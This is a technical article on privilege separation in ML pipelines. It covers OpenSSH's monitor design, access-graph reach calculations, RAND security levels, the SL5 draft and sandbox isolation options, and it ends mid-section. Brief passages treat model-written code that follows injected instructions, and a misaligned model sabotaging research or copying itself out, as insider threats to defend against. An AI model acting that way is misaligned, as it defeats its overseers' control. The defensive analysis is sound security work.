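# Privilege separation in machine learning systems: isolation, service accounts, hardware-held keys and change approval

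## What privilege separation means and what an ML system must keep apart

Privilege separation means giving the parts of a computer system different privileges, so that a fault in one part does not give control of the others. A privilege is the power to read, change, run or approve something. The idea developed around the shared computers of the 1970s, spread to internet services around 2000, and now applies to the systems companies use to train, store, test and serve machine learning (ML) models.

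A company might give one automated account full access to its model pipeline because that is the quickest way to get releases working. The account can edit the training code, read the finished weights (the numbers a model learned in training, which are enough to run it) and release new versions to customers. Anyone who steals the account's credential can copy the weights and run the model elsewhere, without usage rules or monitoring. The thief can also change the training code so that the next model learns a hidden behaviour, or release an altered model to every customer the same day. In the logs, these actions will look like the account's normal activity.

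Separate accounts would have limited what the thief could do, though they would not have prevented the theft. A thief with only the training account could sabotage a training run but could not release the result. A thief with only the release account could publish only versions that someone else had already approved, and could not read the files.

### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary dates from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and hence as the unit of accountability. A principal may be a person, a program, a machine or an AI agent. If six engineers and a nightly job share an account, nobody can work out afterwards which of them released the model.

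The same paper set out eight design principles, some of which *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces to Saltzer's work on Multics, an early multi-user system. The best known is least privilege: every program and every user should work with no more power than the job requires. Another, separation of privilege, asks for two keys where one would open the lock, like a drawer of launch codes with two padlocks. Applied to staff, this becomes separation of duties, under which the person who writes a change cannot also be the one who approves it. (The 1975 name is unfortunate. "Separation of privilege" concerns two consents to one action, while "privilege separation" means splitting a system into parts with different powers. A well-built system wants both.)

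The remaining principles are practical rules. A system should check every access and refuse by default. Its protective mechanism should be small enough for someone to read, and its security should not depend on the design staying secret. Users should share as few mechanisms as possible, and the controls should be easy enough to use that people don't bypass them. The last two are especially hard to follow in ML systems.

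A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system with different privileges and must be checked. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) identify five in a commercial model service: between the client and the interface, between one customer's requests and another's, between the provider and its customers, between the provider and its suppliers, and inside the text that the model reads. The last boundary lies between the developer's instructions, the user's input and material fetched from third parties. No component of current models enforces this boundary, because all of the text reaches the model as one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes).

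The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. It usually includes more than the claim suggests. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) proposes a model in which certain internal modules run only for authorized requests. Its trusted base includes the identity and policy services, the code that compiles policy into routing rules, the routing itself, the signed records of model files, the separation of caches between requests, and the audit tools. The guarantee is deterministic, but it holds only if all of these work correctly.

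Designers also choose whom not to trust. *C8s* (2026), an architecture for Kubernetes (software that schedules programs across many machines), treats the provider's operators as untrusted. It still assumes that whoever racks and cables the machines will not probe the memory or the debug ports. A customer may therefore trust a company to look after the hardware while distrusting it as the operator of the software that divides that hardware into virtual machines.

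### The classic pattern: OpenSSH

Administrators use OpenSSH, which is free software, to log in to remote machines. Its server program, sshd, needs superuser rights (full control of the machine) when it proves the server's identity with a private key, checks a password or opens a terminal for the user. In the older design, the entire process handling a connection kept those rights until the connection closed, so a mistake in any code that handled network data could give an attacker control of the machine.

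*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) splits that process in two. A privileged parent, the monitor, starts a child process and then mostly waits. The child switches to an otherwise unused user identity and confines itself to an empty directory that it cannot write to before it reads any network data. The child does nearly all the work, but it must send the monitor a request over a private channel for anything that needs special rights. The monitor checks each request against a table of what is allowed at that moment. At the start, the child may request key exchange parameters once and a signature once. After the key exchange, it may ask only whether a user name is valid, and after that it may try to authenticate the user. If the child makes a request out of turn, the monitor shuts down.

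When the login succeeds, the child passes its state back to the monitor and exits. The monitor then starts a new process with only the user's rights.

The child needs signatures made with the server's private key, but not the key itself, so it sends the monitor a hash of the exchange and receives a signature. An intruder who takes over the child can misuse signature requests within the limits of the table, but cannot steal the key.

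Provos and colleagues counted the lines of code in OpenSSH and its outside libraries, and found that 17,589 (67.7%) no longer ran with privileges while 8,391 (32.3%) still did. The monitor itself has 900 lines. From this they estimated that two thirds of future programming errors would no longer lead to a takeover, assuming that errors are spread fairly evenly across the code. That assumption is rough, as they acknowledge, and the record of real flaws is better evidence. They examined five earlier or newly discovered holes that had given attackers superuser rights, and the new design contained the damage from each. One was in zlib, a third-party compression library, so no audit of OpenSSH's own source could have found it.

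Separating privileges required changing only about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines of code and adding about 3,000. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds, compared with 0.767 before the change, a difference smaller than the spread of the measurements.

A flaw in the code that stays privileged can still be dangerous. An advisory posted on Openwall (2024) describes a flaw in sshd's privileged code that let an unauthenticated attacker run commands as superuser on common Linux systems. Someone had accidentally removed a safeguard that an earlier patch added. Privilege separation could not help because the faulty code was itself privileged and ran without a sandbox.

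The developers had already begun to split the server further. In OpenSSH's *Splitting sshd*, they said they eventually aimed to put the privileged code in a completely separate program. Version 9.8 removed support for turning privilege separation off, according to the release notes in FreeBSD's *git* log. Version 10.0, released in April 2025, moved the login code into a program with its own memory (OpenSSH, 2025). Another set of OpenSSH release notes lists stricter checks on the data that the separated processes pass to one another. Each split creates a new interface, and an attacker who controls one side will send malformed requests to the other.

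### The stages of an ML system

An ML system is a chain of programs and data stores, but the same two questions apply to each one: what is valuable here, and who needs permission to do what with it?

The chain begins with data intake, where programs collect web pages, buy datasets and accept customer records. Public text needs little secrecy but strong integrity protection, because anyone who can slip documents into the collection can influence the model. Customer records need both secrecy and integrity. Collectors need permission to add raw data, and cleaning jobs need permission to read it and write a cleaned copy. No one needs permission both to collect data and to certify it as clean.

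The training cluster is a large group of accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of ML, and it runs researchers' code on that data. The code, the training recipe and the weights being trained in memory are all valuable. Researchers need to submit jobs and monitor training. Their jobs need permission to read the data and save results, which is separate from permission for the researchers to download those results.

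Checkpoints are copies of the weights that a training job saves at intervals so that it can resume after a machine fails. A late checkpoint is worth nearly as much as the finished model, yet it may be kept in storage that engineers treat as scratch space. The training job must be able to write checkpoints and read the latest one, and test jobs must be able to load them.

A model registry records each model file's version, its origin and the tests it passed. Keeping these records accurate matters more than keeping them secret, because anyone who can swap one entry for another can change which model customers get. Training jobs add entries, a separate approver marks them fit for release, and the serving system only reads them.

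Testers use the evaluation sandbox to find out what a model can do, sometimes by letting it write and run programs. They need to query the model and keep the test material and scores trustworthy. The sandbox should not have access to the registry or the training code, which testing doesn't require and which a failed test could otherwise affect.

Serving means answering customers' requests. *C8s* divides what needs protection during serving into inputs and outputs, artifacts loaded into the workload (weights, keys, private code), and intermediate state such as caches and working memory. The serving software must hold the weights in a form it can compute with. Customers need only the interface, and operators need to start, stop and monitor the service.

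Administration is a separate area that covers the identity system, cloud accounts, deployment tools and backups. These systems may hold little of value themselves, but anyone who controls them can reach everything else, and few people need access to them on an ordinary day.

RAND (2024), a study of how to protect weights from theft, observes that most uses do not require flexible read access to the full weights, so an organization can put them behind an interface that resists copying. Users can then get the model's output without access to the weights, much as an unprivileged OpenSSH process can request a signature without access to the private key.

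### Where ML differs from older systems

An unusually large share of an ML company's value is in a few very large files. RAND puts the training cost of GPT-4 at a reported $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, whereas a thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. *CloakLM* (2026) notes that for many providers the trained model is the entire product. A leak also can't be undone, and RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked. The size of the files helps the defender, since terabytes are harder to move unnoticed than a password list, but it doesn't protect the know-how around them. An engineer can remember the architecture, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that such knowledge is spread over code, documents, conversations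 and people, and that even a brief conversation can reveal some of it.

Researchers also run new code all day. OpenSSH can rely on a table of permissible requests because every login follows the same steps. In research, a rule strict enough to stop an unfamiliar program from reading the weights may also stop a legitimate experiment. Saltzer and Schroeder called this problem confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them, and almost every program on a research cluster is borrowed in this sense.

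Sharing machinery goes against the 1975 principles, but accelerators are so expensive that operators more or less have to do it. Zhou and colleagues describe how a serving system batches requests from different customers and reuses cached work between them, so one customer's traffic affects another's response times. According to *CloakLM*, training tends to run on uniform, purpose-built clusters, while serving is spread over rented accelerators and shared data centres.

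Models now write and run code. Older systems could draw a fairly clean line between principals, the people and programs that hold privileges, and the data they work on. A model is stored as data, but it becomes a principal when it runs with tools attached, sometimes with its own credentials.

### Four adversaries

Zhou and colleagues define six classes of adversary for a model service, from customers who only send queries to attackers in the supply chain. They have no separate class for employees or for code that a model writes. A company needs both classes if it is examining its whole pipeline and not only its public interface.

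An outside intruder starts with no more privileges than any customer and gains more by exploiting a software flaw or using a stolen credential. Privilege separation determines how much else the intruder can reach after the first breach.

An insider already has privileges that the organization granted for good reasons. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* describes a Google software engineer whose job gave him access to confidential details of the company's AI supercomputers. According to the indictment, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account over nearly a year. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August and in September sentenced him on the remaining convictions to one day less than twelve months. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over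 US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. The files concerned chips, networking and the software that coordinates them, so protecting only the model weights would not have kept them safe.

A compromised supplier delivers an attack inside something the company chose to install. *(A)iSpy* (2026) argues that a signed component within the training software can read and alter a model's weights through ordinary operations, and that checks of only the training data or the finished model don't detect this. A signature proves where a component came from, but the company still has to decide whether that component should have the privilege to read or change the weights.

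Code produced by a model is the newest of the four and the hardest to classify. It may be wrong, carry out instructions hidden in a web page the model read, or do something nobody asked for. In each case it runs inside the system with whatever privileges it inherited from the person who launched it, often faster than anyone can read it. Provos and colleagues assumed in their design that an attacker already had complete control of the child process, and considered only what that process could then request. That is probably the right starting assumption for model-written code too, because it doesn't require knowing what the model intended.

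## Mapping who can reach what

A list of permissions shows only what each person and program can do directly. An attacker who takes over one of them may be able to do more, because permissions combine. If one account can edit a file that a second account executes, whoever controls the first can in effect use the second. Anyone planning to separate privileges has to work out these combinations first.

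### The procedure

The first step is to list the assets, meaning anything that someone might want to steal, alter or shut down. Zhou and colleagues' inventory for commercial model services is a useful check. It includes weights, data, the developers' standing instructions to the model, the policies the model should follow, computing time, quotas and billing. A second check is RAND's (2024) list of places where weights need protection: in training, in research, in the company's internal use, behind the public interface, and on the premises of any outside organization that runs the model itself. The asset list should include every copy of the weights, since a thief needs only one.

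The next step is to identify the principals. Staff and service accounts (identities that belong to programs and carry their own permissions) are easy to list. Zhou and colleagues also count resellers that relay traffic, upstream suppliers, and third parties whose web pages and files end up in the model's input. An AI agent with credentials gets its own entry.

The engineer then fills in an access matrix, with a row for each principal and a column for each asset. Each cell records whether the principal may read, write, run or approve the asset.

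Turning the matrix into a graph also requires knowing which programs act on which assets. The graph has an arrow from principal p to principal q if p can write or approve something that q executes, loads or takes its permissions from, or if p can start programs that run under q's identity. An arrow means that p can direct at least some of what q does.

To find everything p can reach, start with a set that contains only p. Add every principal that an arrow from a member of the set leads to, and repeat until a round adds nobody. Call the result C(p), and let M(q) stand for the permissions in q's row. Then:

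reach(p) = the union of M(q) over every q in C(p)

With six principals, at most five rounds can add a new one, so a person can do this on paper. A short program can do the same for thousands of accounts.

The method treats partial control of an account as full control, so it sometimes overstates what someone can reach. That is the safer error in a first map, and an assessor can check the doubtful arrows later. But the method assumes that every program works as designed, so the graph can miss paths opened by software flaws.

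### A worked example

Imagine a laboratory that has trained a model with one trillion parameters and stores each parameter in two bytes. The weights take up 10^12 × 2 bytes, or 2 TB. The laboratory's access matrix looks like this:

| | Training data | Training code | Weight store (2 TB per copy) | Model registry | Live service | Identity system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | read | read, write, run | – | read | – | – |
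| Training account | read | read | read, write | read, write | – | – |
| Evaluation account | – | – | read | – | – | – |
| Release approver | – | – | – | read, approve | – | – |
| Serving account | – | – | read | read | run | – |
| Administrator | – | – | – | – | run | read, write |

The weight store holds the checkpoints and the finished model. Customers use the live service, and the administrator grants permissions in the identity system.

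The arrows come from how the programs work. The training account runs the training code, which researchers can edit and start. The serving account loads whichever model version the registry lists as approved. Before loading a file, it checks the file against a hash (a short fingerprint) in the registry entry, so overwriting a file in the weight store doesn't change what customers get. Every account gets its permissions from the identity system.

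The training account has no permission on the live service, but it has write access to the registry so that each training job can record its own result. That access covers every field of every entry, including the hash and the field that marks a version as approved. An attacker with this account can save an altered model, add it to the registry and mark it approved. The serving account will then load it at the next update, without the release approver ever receiving a request.

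A researcher can do the same in one more step by editing the code that the training account runs. The researcher's row is blank under both the weight store and the live service, but the calculation shows that the researcher can reach both.

The training account only needs to submit new entries. Suppose the laboratory takes away its write permission and lets it submit entries that the registry always stores as unapproved. The arrow from the training account to the serving account disappears, and the path to production goes with it. Counting the assets on which each principal holds any permission gives:

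| | In its own row | Reach before the change | Reach after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Training account | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Evaluation account | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Release approver | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Serving account | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Administrator | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The approver's 3 overstates their access in the way described above. Approving a version lets a person choose what the serving account loads, which is much less access than reading the weights. The administrator's 6 is accurate, because an administrator who can edit the identity system can grant any permission to anyone.

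The researcher can still reach the weight store after the change, because the researcher writes the training job's code and the job has to read and write weights. The laboratory can't remove the job's access without stopping training, so it needs a different kind of control, such as code review or a cap on how much data can leave.

In a larger graph, a program can find which permissions to remove. The engineer gives each permission a weight for how disruptive its removal would be, with an infinite weight if the work requires it. The program then finds the set with the lowest total weight whose removal separates a principal from an asset, which graph theorists call a minimum cut. If that total is infinite, the engineer can't separate the two just by removing permissions that the work doesn't require.

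### Matching the separation to the adversary

The map shows where boundaries are missing. How strong each boundary should be depends on who might attack it, and AI companies and their critics mostly judge this using a scale from RAND's 2024 study. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts to sort attacks into five classes by the people, time, money and prior access behind them. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each strong enough to withstand the matching class. The attack sizes below are as reprinted in RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights, and the measures are a selection from the 2024 study. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

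| Level | Attack it should withstand | Rough size of the attack | Separation measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Least privilege, limits on account sharing, access logs |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or one employee with access | Weights on dedicated devices behind a copy-resistant interface, two independent layers of security |
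| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on output rate, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Weights on a fully isolated network except for production use, eight independent layers |

Choosing an adversary changes how an assessor uses the graph. For an opportunistic outsider, the assessor starts from the credentials a thief is likely to steal. The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. From SL3 upwards, every employee's row is a starting point. If the example laboratory worries about its own researchers, it needs SL3 or better around the weight store, because a researcher can already reach the weights through a training job. At SL4, RAND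 stops trusting software assurances and general-purpose hardware at critical points, so chip suppliers and people with physical access to the machines belong on the map as principals.

Strong security in one place doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, and escalating privileges is a separate entry from finding an additional, less secure copy. A laboratory could close every path in its graph and still have the weights stolen from a copy that the graph doesn't include.

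RAND says the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also said the weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

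The example suggests that the second argument is partly about what to count. Only three programs have permissions on the weight store, so a list of authorized people would be empty, yet the researcher and the administrator can both reach the weights. A limit on headcount probably means little unless it applies to the calculated number of people who can reach the weights. RAND's own suggestion, narrower interfaces to the weights, would reduce that number without removing anyone from a project.

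### The draft standard for SL5

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was impossible to achieve at the time. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 within the Institute for Security and Technology, aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for an AI company to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The group published its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, version 0.1 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though according to the draft, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

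The draft is meant mainly for a company close to fully automating its AI research and defending against RAND's fifth class of attacker. RAND considered only the theft of weights in 2024, but the draft also covers research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, inputs that an attacker could poison, and outputs from which someone could copy a model's abilities. It aims to keep all of these secret, unaltered and available. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned model that sabotages research or copies itself out as a form of insider. Many defences against states should also help against such a model, but version 0.1 has no measures specific to that threat.

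The draft takes the form of an overlay on SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. Many controls in the catalogue leave blanks for each organization to fill in, and an overlay fills them in for a particular purpose and adds guidance. For example, one control requires an organization to authenticate devices before they connect, and leaves it to the organization to specify which devices. The draft specifies the AI accelerators inside weight enclaves, the isolated zones for systems that handle weights directly. It adds that these chips must prove their identity with keys anchored in hardware. Thiergart and colleagues chose this form because high-security organizations already use the catalogue, and because an overlay shows only what SL5 would add. (NIST has a separate project to write its own SP 800-53 overlays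 for AI systems, which began with a concept paper in August 2025.)

Version 0.1 is deliberately incomplete. It mainly covers measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting, and leaves most controls from existing high-security baselines to later revisions. A company that met every requirement in it would still fall short of SL5. The draft also does not settle whether a private employer can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data.

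Timing is another problem. The draft's target is 2028 or 2029, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive after automated AI research. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies can already use proven technology to build facilities that protect models from advanced states, if the facilities only run models. The two views seem compatible, since a facility that only runs models repeats a fixed job, while a research cluster has to accept new code every day.

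### What the map misses

**Inherited roles.** A role is a named bundle of permissions. Many systems allow one role to include another, or apply a permission on a folder to everything inside it. An engineer who fills in the matrix from each asset's own list will miss these inherited permissions. Suppose the example's evaluation account belongs to a group for automated jobs, and someone once gave that group write access to the registry. The account can then reach three assets, including the live service, but the map shows only one. Code that a model writes during a test might be able to reach them too. It is safer to fill in each cell by checking what the account can actually do.

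**Notebooks.** A notebook is an interactive page where a researcher can run code and see the result immediately. In the example, researchers reach the training account through saved training code, which a colleague could review first. A notebook running under that account gives them the same access without that chance for review, and it may keep credentials and data in memory for days. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside weight enclaves, where all code must be tested and signed. Outside the enclaves, they allow unreviewed experiments, including those written by models, to run in confined environments. The ban will probably be hardest on researchers who study a model's internal workings, because they need direct access to the weights and often need to see one result before choosing what to examine next.

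**Shared storage.** Suppose a training job fails and an engineer copies its latest checkpoint to a scratch directory to find out why. Everyone who can read that directory can now read 2 TB of weights, even though the permissions on the weight store haven't changed. Searching for very large files may not find the copy, because training software usually splits a checkpoint into many smaller files. A scratch directory on a secure server satisfies the recommendation in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* to keep weights on secure servers and off local devices. RAND's 2024 advice is stricter. It recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with access controls, and describes this as a prerequisite for many other forms of control.

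The map works less well for know-how than for things that stay in one place. In July 2026 RAND extended its framework to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Unlike a stolen model, which is useful immediately, a stolen technique is useful only to someone with the computing power and skill to apply it, but that person can also apply it to every later model.

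RAND identifies 44 ways to steal insights. Its experts rated several of them, including exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and former employees, as feasible even for amateurs. The access matrix records only current permissions, but people can remember what they read after losing access. For know-how, the relevant list is therefore everyone who has ever had access, including people who have changed teams or left.

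The graph can show one of these leaks. RAND warns that an internal coding assistant with broad access to a company's code may reveal restricted material to staff who aren't allowed to see it. If the engineer lists the assistant as a principal and draws an arrow to it from everyone who can query it, the calculation will show the problem. The remedy is to give the assistant only the permissions of the person asking.

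For the rest, RAND relies mainly on compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. This starts at level 2 of RAND's five levels for insights, where teams informally share sensitive work only with those who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorized members, and level 4 separates the compartments cryptographically. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. RAND admits that this rule is especially hard on AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. A company can set different levels for different assets. If it thinks thieves are more likely to target its weights, for instance, it can choose level 4 for the weights and level 2 for its insights.

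## Isolating workloads that share machines and accelerators

The reach calculation leaves out paths opened by software flaws, and programs that share a machine are especially exposed to them.

To open a file, send data or start another program, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. One kernel normally controls the whole machine and serves every program on it, so a single flaw in the kernel can defeat the permissions that separate those programs. The options for isolating a workload differ mainly in how much of the shared kernel an untrusted program can access.

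### From a sandboxed process to a separate machine

The lightest option is a process sandbox, which runs a program on the ordinary kernel but blocks most of the operations it can request. OpenSSH's unprivileged child process is an early example. Newer Linux sandboxes use Landlock, a kernel feature that limits which files and network ports a program can use, and seccomp, which blocks chosen system calls. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines the two to confine commands that AI agents run on a developer's computer.

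In this design, the kernel enforces the rules that someone can write in advance, such as which folders a command may read. A supervising process handles decisions that depend on what the program does, such as which address it contacts. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so the program can't swap in another address after the check. A developer can also split a task into stages so that no single stage can both read private files and use the network. However, the sandbox doesn't inspect what one stage passes to the next, so a hijacked stage can still send misleading data to later stages.

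Every process sandbox still shares the whole host kernel. Wang and Zheng, who built Sandlock, leave kernel flaws out of their threat model and recommend a small virtual machine instead of Sandlock for hostile code from several customers.

A container packages a program with its libraries and gives it a private view of the machine. Linux creates this view with namespaces (separate lists of files, processes and network connections), control groups (limits on memory and processor time) and seccomp filters (limits on system calls). Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, consider the filter the most important for security. A strict filter is hard to build because blocking more calls will eventually break someone's software. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, but in a study they cite, a typical Ubuntu installation needed 224, plus 52 kinds of device request.

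To get out of a container, an attacker needs one usable flaw in the kernel or in the program that sets the container up. Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, list seven from 2022 to 2024. One of them, Dirty Pipe, was a kernel flaw that let an unprivileged user write to memory that should have been read-only. Another, Leaky Vessels, was in runc, a widely used program for starting containers, which left a container holding a reference into the host's file system. (Moore and Zenla work for Edera, a company whose product replaces containers with virtual machines. The flaws themselves are public record.)

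gVisor, from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and answers the container's system calls, while a helper handles files. The documentation of Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for running agents, explains that an attacker who exploits a container escape reaches only this substitute kernel. The attacker would then have to break the host kernel as well, using the much smaller set of calls that the Sentry makes. Moore and Zenla object that the host's kernel and file system are still shared, which is true. gVisor narrows the path to the host kernel but doesn't close it.

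gVisor reimplements Linux, and some programs behave differently under it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a sandbox service for training and testing models that began with gVisor alone. Its operators later moved some workloads to Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines, because Kata behaves more like ordinary Linux.

A virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel, and the processor's virtualization hardware stops that kernel from accessing the host's memory. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, provides the VM's virtual disks and network cards. A microVM is a VM with nearly everything optional removed. Amazon built the Firecracker microVM for Lambda, a service that runs customers' short programs. Lambda originally gave each customer a VM and ran their programs in containers inside it. Starting in 2018, Amazon moved to a separate microVM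 for each running copy of a program.

Firecracker uses KVM, the virtualization support in the Linux kernel, but replaces QEMU, the usual monitor. QEMU has more than 1.4 million lines of code, and Firecracker has about 50,000. Firecracker gives the guest a plain virtual disk instead of access to the host's file system, because file system code is large and complicated. The monitor also runs in a sandbox that allows only 24 system calls. An attacker who controls everything in the guest must therefore break the monitor and then its sandbox, or find a flaw in KVM.

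Moore and Zenla argue that this still leaves too much to trust. KVM is part of Linux, so the whole host kernel stays in the trusted computing base. Agache and colleagues accept that the base is larger, but they cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, which in their experience largely overlaps with the code the monitor uses. Their argument seems more useful to an engineer, because a bug matters most if an attacker can reach it. But it relies on past bugs, and some designers prefer hypervisors small enough to verify formally.

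A full VM boots an ordinary operating system on a wide range of emulated hardware. There is only a weak security case for ranking it above the microVM, as lists of isolation methods often do. Both rely on the same processor hardware, and a full VM usually exposes far more monitor code (QEMU emulates more than 40 devices). *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which describes the platform on which the AI company DeepSeek runs its agents, gives the two the same top rating for isolation. DeepSeek uses full VMs for software that needs them, such as Android and graphical programs.

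A dedicated machine has no neighbours to attack, so an intruder has to go through the network or the management system, or leave something in the firmware for the machine's next user. But dedicated machines cost more. Moore and Zenla found that Amazon's whole machines started at more than $4 an hour, while its smallest shared instance cost less than one cent an hour. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since a whole machine does far more work, but a job that needs a fraction of a processor for two minutes can't use the extra capacity.

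### What the boundaries cost

In 2020 the main arguments for microVMs were low memory overhead and fast boot times. Agache and colleagues measured an overhead of about 3 MB for each Firecracker VM, compared with 13 MB for Intel's Cloud Hypervisor and 131 MB for QEMU. Firecracker reached application code in less than 125 milliseconds. It was weakest on storage, where a guest completed about 13,000 small reads per second from a drive capable of more than 340,000. Network throughput was around 15 gigabits per second, compared with 44 on the host. Agache and colleagues expected to improve both.

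Moore and Zenla timed the complete start of a container, with its files already on the machine. Docker took 0.57 seconds, gVisor 0.68, Kata 1.9 and Firecracker 2.4. Firecracker's figure is much higher than in 2020 because it includes everything around the VM's boot as well as the boot itself. Start-up time also varies a good deal with the hardware. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), a study of confidential containers for Arm processors, reports 0.43 seconds for Docker and 6.7 for Kata.

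Once a workload is running, the performance overhead of isolation depends on what the workload does. On a pure arithmetic test, Moore and Zenla found that Docker, gVisor and Kata performed within 1% of one another. Firecracker ran at half their speed, probably because the tool that launched it made poor use of its four processors. Calls that create new processes were faster in Kata and Firecracker than in Docker. A web-server test took 220 ms under gVisor and 15 ms under Docker.

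gVisor's *Performance Guide* explains the pattern. Arithmetic runs directly on the processor, so training and data processing lose little, but system calls and file operations pass through additional layers of software. Whether that matters depends on what else the program is waiting for. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment of agents in healthcare, puts gVisor's cost at about 2 to 5 ms per new network connection and 20 to 40% on sequential file reads. Each request to the model took 500 to 3,000 ms, so the agents' users would not have noticed.

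Process sandboxes add very little overhead. Sandlock added about 5 ms to the start of a command, and a Redis database inside it handled 75,200 writes a second, compared with 75,500 without it. Network messages that the supervisor had to check were slower, with a round trip of 55 microseconds instead of 20.

The isolation boundary often accounts for only a small part of an agent's startup time. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) found that starting a container whose files were not yet on the machine took 17.4 seconds, 15.0 of which were spent downloading and unpacking one layer of software libraries. An operator who chooses containers over microVMs to save a second or two is probably not addressing the main source of delay. Sivaraman and colleagues reduced the delay more by restoring a saved copy of memory with a library already loaded, which took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

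Operators can also hide the delay by starting sandboxes before anyone asks for them. The number of spares to keep is the rate of requests multiplied by the time each start takes. DeepSeek's platform creates more than 5,000 sandboxes a second at its peak, which would require at least 625 spares if each start takes 125 ms and at least 12,000 if it takes 2.4 seconds. *Sandman* (2026), which describes another production sandbox service, found that starting sandboxes early shortened the wait for grading a model's work but reserved more processor time. Its paired runs did not establish that training became faster overall.

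Memory limits how many sandboxes fit on a machine. Huang and colleagues report up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs per machine. *VenusRL* (2026) reports that a machine with 400 GB of memory held 100 sandboxes when the scheduler reserved each one's declared maximum, 743 when it counted the memory they actually used, and 905 when identical sandboxes also shared one copy of the same memory pages.

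When customers share a machine, Agache and colleagues advise against both that last step and file sharing, because a program can time its own memory accesses to learn what another customer's program has been reading. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) measured such a channel through the page cache, where the kernel keeps recently used file contents. The receiving program misread fewer than 0.1% of bits under Docker and under one mode of gVisor, and fewer than 2% under gVisor's default mode. Adding a second kernel does little to prevent this kind of leak if both workloads read the same stored file. The VenusRL figures suggest that an operator can give up page sharing between customers and keep most of the density (743 is 82% of 905).

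Workloads that share a machine can also slow each other down. In *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025), a test program ran beside up to seven others that put heavy load on memory. Ordinary containers and gVisor slowed as the load grew because they competed for the same locks in the host kernel. Firecracker allocated its memory at the start, and its speed stayed steady afterwards.

The table summarizes the options. Its start-up times come from Wang and Zheng for the process sandbox and from Moore and Zenla for containers, gVisor and microVMs. Its memory figures come from Agache and colleagues.

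| Boundary | What enforces it | Code shared with neighbours | What an attacker must break | Start-up | Main running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel rules and a supervisor | Whole host kernel | The kernel or the supervisor | About 6 ms | Slower supervised network traffic |
| Container | Namespaces, resource limits, call filter | Host kernel and container tools | The kernel or the container tools | 0.57 s | Little for computation |
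| Container with gVisor | User-space kernel | Smaller part of the host kernel | The user-space kernel, then the host kernel | 0.68 s | Slower system calls and file access |
| MicroVM | Processor hardware, KVM, small monitor | KVM and the kernel code the monitor uses | The monitor and its sandbox, or KVM | 1.9–2.4 s | 3–13 MB of memory, slower storage |
| Full VM | Processor hardware, KVM, large monitor | As for a microVM | The monitor or KVM | Seconds | About 131 MB of memory |
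| Dedicated machine | Physical separation | None on the machine itself | The network, management system or firmware | – | Price of a whole machine |

### Model files that run code

An isolation boundary should be as strong as the code running behind it requires, and some of that code arrives in files that look like data. *DITTO* (2026) divides the formats for storing models into data-based and code-based ones. Safetensors is a data-based format that holds the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Pickle, a general Python format, is code-based. A pickle file contains instructions that the loading program carries out to rebuild the model.

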